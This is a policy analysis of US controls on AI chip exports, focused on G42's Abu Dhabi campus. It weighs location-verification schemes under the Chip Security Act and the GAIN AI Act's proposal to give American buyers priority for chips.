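*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough public assessment of the idea. They compared the possible methods on accuracy, security, how easily inspectors can repeat them, and whether outsiders can verify the results. They preferred pings backed by physical inspections to video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew.

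They support location verification because it would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think its "significant shortcomings", such as its inability to show who is using a chip, have had too little attention. They advise BIS to let companies try different methods at first and to standardise later if one proves best. They would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. They want an independent operator certified by BIS to run the servers, because a seller checking its own customers would have an incentive to find no violations.

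CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024 another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was much more optimistic. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The gap probably reflects what each proposal includes. A software update and a few servers may well be cheap, but an independent operator, a register of every chip and inspectors to follow up leads are not. The 2024 figure still circulates in the debate, but it is a poor guide to the cost of the system CSET recommends.

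The chip industry has questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

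Nvidia's own products support his account, however. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Dorsey adds that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on the older H100.

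The claim that location checks are infeasible is therefore hard to defend, but the objection that they are untested has some merit. Fleet Intelligence covers only about 4% as many chips as the full Abu Dhabi campus could hold. It also relies on signed reports from the customer's own machines, and these work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Pings sent by an independent operator would provide stronger evidence.

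Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that even better-engineered location checks would not show who is using a chip or for what purpose. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### What the bill would do in Abu Dhabi

The March text of the Chip Security Act appears to cover the chips at Stargate UAE. The approved entities there no longer need licences for advanced chips, so a law that applied only to licensed exports would miss almost everything at the campus. But the March text applies to any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and the provision that Rehman quotes does not mention licences. The original bill defined covered chips by classification, which does not change when BIS exempts a buyer. The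 final text could still exclude the campus if it changes that definition or exempts trusted buyers.

The March text describes audits at the end user's "approved destination", which a licence would normally name. This could cause trouble for licence-free shipments, because someone would have to record separately where the chips should be. CSET's central register would solve this, and the Commerce Department could create one through its regulations.

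The act would therefore restore one of the safeguards that critics of the July 2026 rule thought had been lost. It would make location checks a legal duty, whereas G42's promises about monitoring are voluntary or unpublished. The checks would probably work well at G42's campus. The planned GB300 systems are part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so they support its signed reports, and inspectors can count racks at one large site far more easily than chips scattered among dozens of resellers. A ping would quickly show whether a rack had gone to China. It would probably miss a transfer from G42 to an unapproved company a few miles away, which would also be illegal without a licence, so the campus would need inspections as well.

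Timing is a bigger weakness. If Trump signs the defence bill in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require location checks. Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt to be complete in January 2028, so most of its chips could arrive before the rule takes effect. The March text refers to chips that a company "exported", and it is unclear whether that would cover earlier deliveries. Nvidia could close the gap by requiring Fleet Intelligence at the site now. Core42 rents out computing power, so it seems to fall under Nvidia's requirement for non-US neoclouds, but Nvidia has given no start date. G42 might also fall outside that requirement if it becomes an American company, as BIS has asked.

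War would make the results of location checks harder to interpret. A chip stops responding if a missile destroys it or cuts it off from the network, just as a stolen chip might. During an outage as long as Amazon's in 2026, BIS would have thousands of unresponsive chips to investigate, at sites that inspectors might be unable to visit.

Diversion is also probably not the main danger at this campus, because G42 and its American partners want the chips in Abu Dhabi, where they have the power supply to run them. A Chinese company could rent those chips, a thief could copy model weights from them, or the Emirati government could seize the site, and every chip would still pass its location check. The original bill's requirement that exporters report unauthorised use might help with the rented chips, but only if an exporter learned of it.

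Remote access needs separate rules. The Commerce Department has issued some. Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act contains language aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres. That language could matter more for Abu Dhabi than the location checks.

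## Should US buyers come first, as the GAIN AI Act proposed?

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Senators Jim Banks, Republican of Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, Democrat of Massachusetts, proposed it in September 2025 as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill (NDAA). The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December.

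The act would probably not have affected the Abu Dhabi campus, but its sponsors' argument applies to chips sold to G42 as much as to chips sold to Chinese companies. They held that chips are scarce, so every chip sold abroad is one an American buyer has to wait for.

### Whether chips or electricity were scarce

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Each chip also needs two things in limited supply: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Gregory Allen, one of the CSIS visitors to the UAE, said that since 2022 many more customers had wanted Nvidia's chips than TSMC could supply. He argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that without export controls, sales to China would have left fewer chips for buyers elsewhere, especially in the United States.

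In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and American Compass gave evidence of a chip shortage. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and some analysts expected chip packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. The groups also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out".

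Nvidia later said that the shortage was in cloud rentals, not chips. It also said that selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China, had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the CAIS Action Fund found this unconvincing because the H20 and Nvidia's other chips use the same components and factories. Nvidia's argument would be weaker still for the B30A, a planned chip for China. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* described it as based on Blackwell and more powerful than the H100. The analyst Paul Triolo offered a more modest defence, saying that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips.

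Executives at two big cloud companies suggested that a lack of power or space was holding them back more than a lack of chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes their remarks to investors in late October 2025. Andrew Jassy of Amazon said "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might move to chips at some point. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said her company had been short of space or power, not processors, for the past few years.

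That shift may have come quickly. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had called TSMC's output their bottleneck and told him not to worry about other constraints. Wei had a reason to stress demand, because he was explaining why TSMC was spending heavily on new factories. But Jassy and Hood were also explaining their own companies' limits, and none of the three was describing the whole market.

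Whether sending chips to Abu Dhabi hurts American companies depends on whether they are shorter of power or of chips. If they have chips that they cannot plug in, sending one to a site with spare electricity does them little harm. If they have powered buildings standing empty, exporting that chip delays them. The argument for the campus therefore depends on power being the tighter limit, while the argument for the GAIN AI Act depends on chips being scarcer. The evidence from 2025 favours the campus's defenders for the largest companies. It is weaker for start-ups and universities, which cannot order on Amazon's scale and may wait longer for the remaining chips.

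### What a seller would have had to certify

The version printed in the Congressional Record on 2 September 2025 as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside three favoured country groups, A:4, A:5 and A:6. For a much smaller set of destinations, exporters would also have had to certify that American buyers came first, and BIS would have had to reject any application without that certification.

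The seller had to confirm that it had given Americans a right of first refusal. This meant publishing the price and quantity of the planned sale, waiting at least 15 business days for American requests, and giving those requests preference. It also had to confirm that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers. It could not offer foreign buyers a better price or terms than American buyers.

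An early draft also required sellers to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American competitors outside the buyers' home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). The Congressional Record text has no such clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the version the Senate passed 77–20 on 9 October included it. Baker Botts lists it in a note on Mondaq, but *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. That summary is probably the better guide, because it is more detailed and otherwise matches the September text almost point for point.

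### Which countries the act covered

The certificate applied to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and to "countries of concern". The September text defined a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, assessed as hosting or intending to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Pagano and colleagues give the same definition for the version the Senate passed.

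The UAE was then in Country Group D:4, which did not put it on either list. It is not under a US arms embargo, so whether the priority rule covered it depended on a finding by the intelligence director. Such a finding was plausible, because news organisations had reported since 2021 that the US suspected China of building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi, which the UAE denied. But the director had not publicly made one, and without it the rule did not cover the UAE.

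Banks and Warren removed the uncertainty on 6 November, when they and four other senators introduced the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* as a separate bill. It defined countries of concern as those in BIS's groups D:5 and E, plus Macau and Hong Kong, about two dozen in all by Brookings's count. A companion bill, introduced in the House a week earlier, used the same list. The UAE was not on the list then and is not on it now. Both bills would still have covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi if it tried to buy chips, but not if it rented them.

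| | September text | November bills |
|---|---|---|
| Would sales to the UAE have needed a certificate in 2025? | Only if the intelligence director named it | No |
| Would sales to G42 need one now? | No | No |
| Clause on undercutting US firms | No | No |
| Exemption for trusted US companies abroad | No | Yes |

The September text would not cover G42 today, even if the director named the UAE, because the certificate was part of a licence application. The act required no licence for countries in group A:5, which the UAE joined in July 2026. As an approved entity, G42 does not need BIS's own licence either.

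A "sense of Congress" in the September text was more threatening to the campus. In it, the sponsors wrote that the Commerce Department should deny licences for the most powerful AI chips, those scoring 4,800 or more on BIS's measure of processing performance. They named no countries. Tom's Hardware puts the H100 at 16,000 and Nvidia's newer B300 at 60,000, so if the department had followed this advice, it would have refused every chip planned for Stargate UAE. But a sense of Congress is only an opinion, and BIS approved G42's first 35,000 chips the same month the senators introduced their narrower bill.

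### An order for G42

Suppose that in late 2025 G42 orders 100,000 chips, its reported share for one year, while an American start-up is waiting for 1,000. The November bills would not move the start-up ahead of G42. Nvidia would apply for an ordinary licence for the UAE, and BIS would decide on security grounds. The September text would give the same result unless the intelligence director had named the UAE.

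If the director has named it, Nvidia must post the price and quantity and wait three weeks. The start-up asks for its 1,000 chips and gets them at G42's price, because the text lets Americans buy a smaller quantity on otherwise identical terms. The start-up needs about 2 megawatts of power to run them. G42 could still get the other 99,000, but Microsoft or Amazon could claim those in the same three weeks.

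The backlog condition is much harder to meet. Nvidia must certify that it has no unfilled American requests for this chip or anything comparable, so one other company still waiting would block the entire sale. If TSMC's production lines are full, Nvidia also cannot easily claim that making 99,000 chips for G42 does not reduce the capacity available to American buyers. The early draft's clause on undercutting would have been even harder to meet, since G42 wants to sell AI services abroad in competition with American cloud companies.

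In a shortage, the September text would have worked almost as a ban on sales to the listed countries. The November bills softened it by counting a request as backlogged only if the customer has documented it and the seller cannot fill it within the industry's normal lead times. If the normal wait is 12 months, a start-up's request that has been waiting for nine does not count as backlogged, and the sale abroad can proceed.

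Neither version would have helped a start-up much in competing with larger American buyers. The November bills expressly bar officials from choosing between American customers, so Nvidia could fill Microsoft's order before a start-up's. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that AI companies were reluctant to speak about the bill because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line", which the act would not have prevented.

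### The exemption for American data centres abroad

The November bills included an exemption that matters more to Abu Dhabi than the priority rule. It would have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to any country not on the list without the usual licence, provided that they still owned and controlled the chips once in operation. To qualify, a company would have had to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards, pass an annual audit or attestation, and keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could have held no more than 10% of the company.

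Microsoft could probably have used this exemption for its own Emirati data centres. OpenAI and Oracle might not have been able to use it at Stargate UAE, because operating the chips would not be enough if G42 owns them. G42 would have struggled to qualify even after becoming an American company. Its Emirati shareholders would not have counted against it, since the UAE is not a country of concern, but it would have needed as much computing power in the United States as abroad.

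These conditions address two of the campus's dangers, theft of model weights and a shift in the balance of compute. They would do little now, because the July 2026 rule also exempts approved companies from licences, but without requiring audits or limiting the computing power they hold abroad. A company with BIS approval would have no reason to apply for the stricter status.

### Supporters and opponents

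Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that if chip companies had enough chips for everyone, as they claimed, the measure would cost them nothing, because they could meet American demand and then export the rest.

Microsoft also backed the act. It had commercial reasons to do so whether or not chips were short, because it competes with Chinese companies in renting out computing power, and the November exemption would have made it easier for Microsoft to build abroad. Scarcity does not fully explain its support, given what Hood had told investors.

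In its commentary, Brookings argues that the act would do harm even in a well-supplied market, because a buyer who knows that someone else can take the deal at the last moment will offer less or go to another supplier. This argument applies to every version of the act. Brookings also objected that public notices would give foreign competitors useful information about American companies' sales. That is a fair criticism of the September text, which required sellers to publish prices, but it is weaker against the November Senate bill, under which sellers need not disclose prices, customers, contract terms or delivery schedules.

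Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied against the act. Nvidia compared it to the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* made the same comparison and also objected that the act covered older chips. The comparison fits the early draft but not the later versions. The Diffusion Rule applied nearly worldwide, and Tom's Hardware understood the early draft to put Americans ahead of buyers in allied countries too. The November list includes only China and other countries that already face severe restrictions.

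David Sacks at the White House argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States would lose the AI race to Huawei unless it sold more widely, especially to allies. In September 2025 he urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration also feared that the act would conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China.

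### How Congress dropped it, and what followed

The House had never adopted the measure. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, tried to add it to the House defence bill but could not get a floor vote. In early December, as negotiators merged the House and Senate bills, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that the act was not expected to survive, but that limits on American investment in Chinese technology were expected to. Congress enacted the defence bill that month without the act.

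Several of the GAIN AI Act's sponsors had already moved to a simpler approach. On 4 December 2025, Tom Cotton, Chris Coons and Dave McCormick, who had sponsored that act a month earlier, joined three other senators in introducing the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025*, which would forbid BIS to license any advanced chips for foreign adversaries. A ban avoids arguments about what counts as a backlog, and it does not depend on chips being scarce. The AI OVERWATCH Act, now part of the fiscal 2027 defence talks, likewise focuses on licences for countries of concern.

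The idea of putting US buyers first did survive in regulation. After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, BIS issued a rule in January 2026 requiring exporters to certify that US supply is sufficient and that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity from American customers. The rule also limits sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. This is close to what Banks and Warren had proposed, but it does not apply to the UAE.

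BIS wrote in the July 2026 rule that Emirati access to chips would come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but nothing in the rule enforces this. BIS did not require Nvidia to check for waiting American customers, and it no longer receives licence applications in which it could ask about them. The promised Emirati investment in American data centres would help the buildout but also add to the demand for chips. BIS could make supply to American buyers a condition of renewing G42's approval in April 2027. Until then, Nvidia can fill G42's orders ahead of the start-up's.
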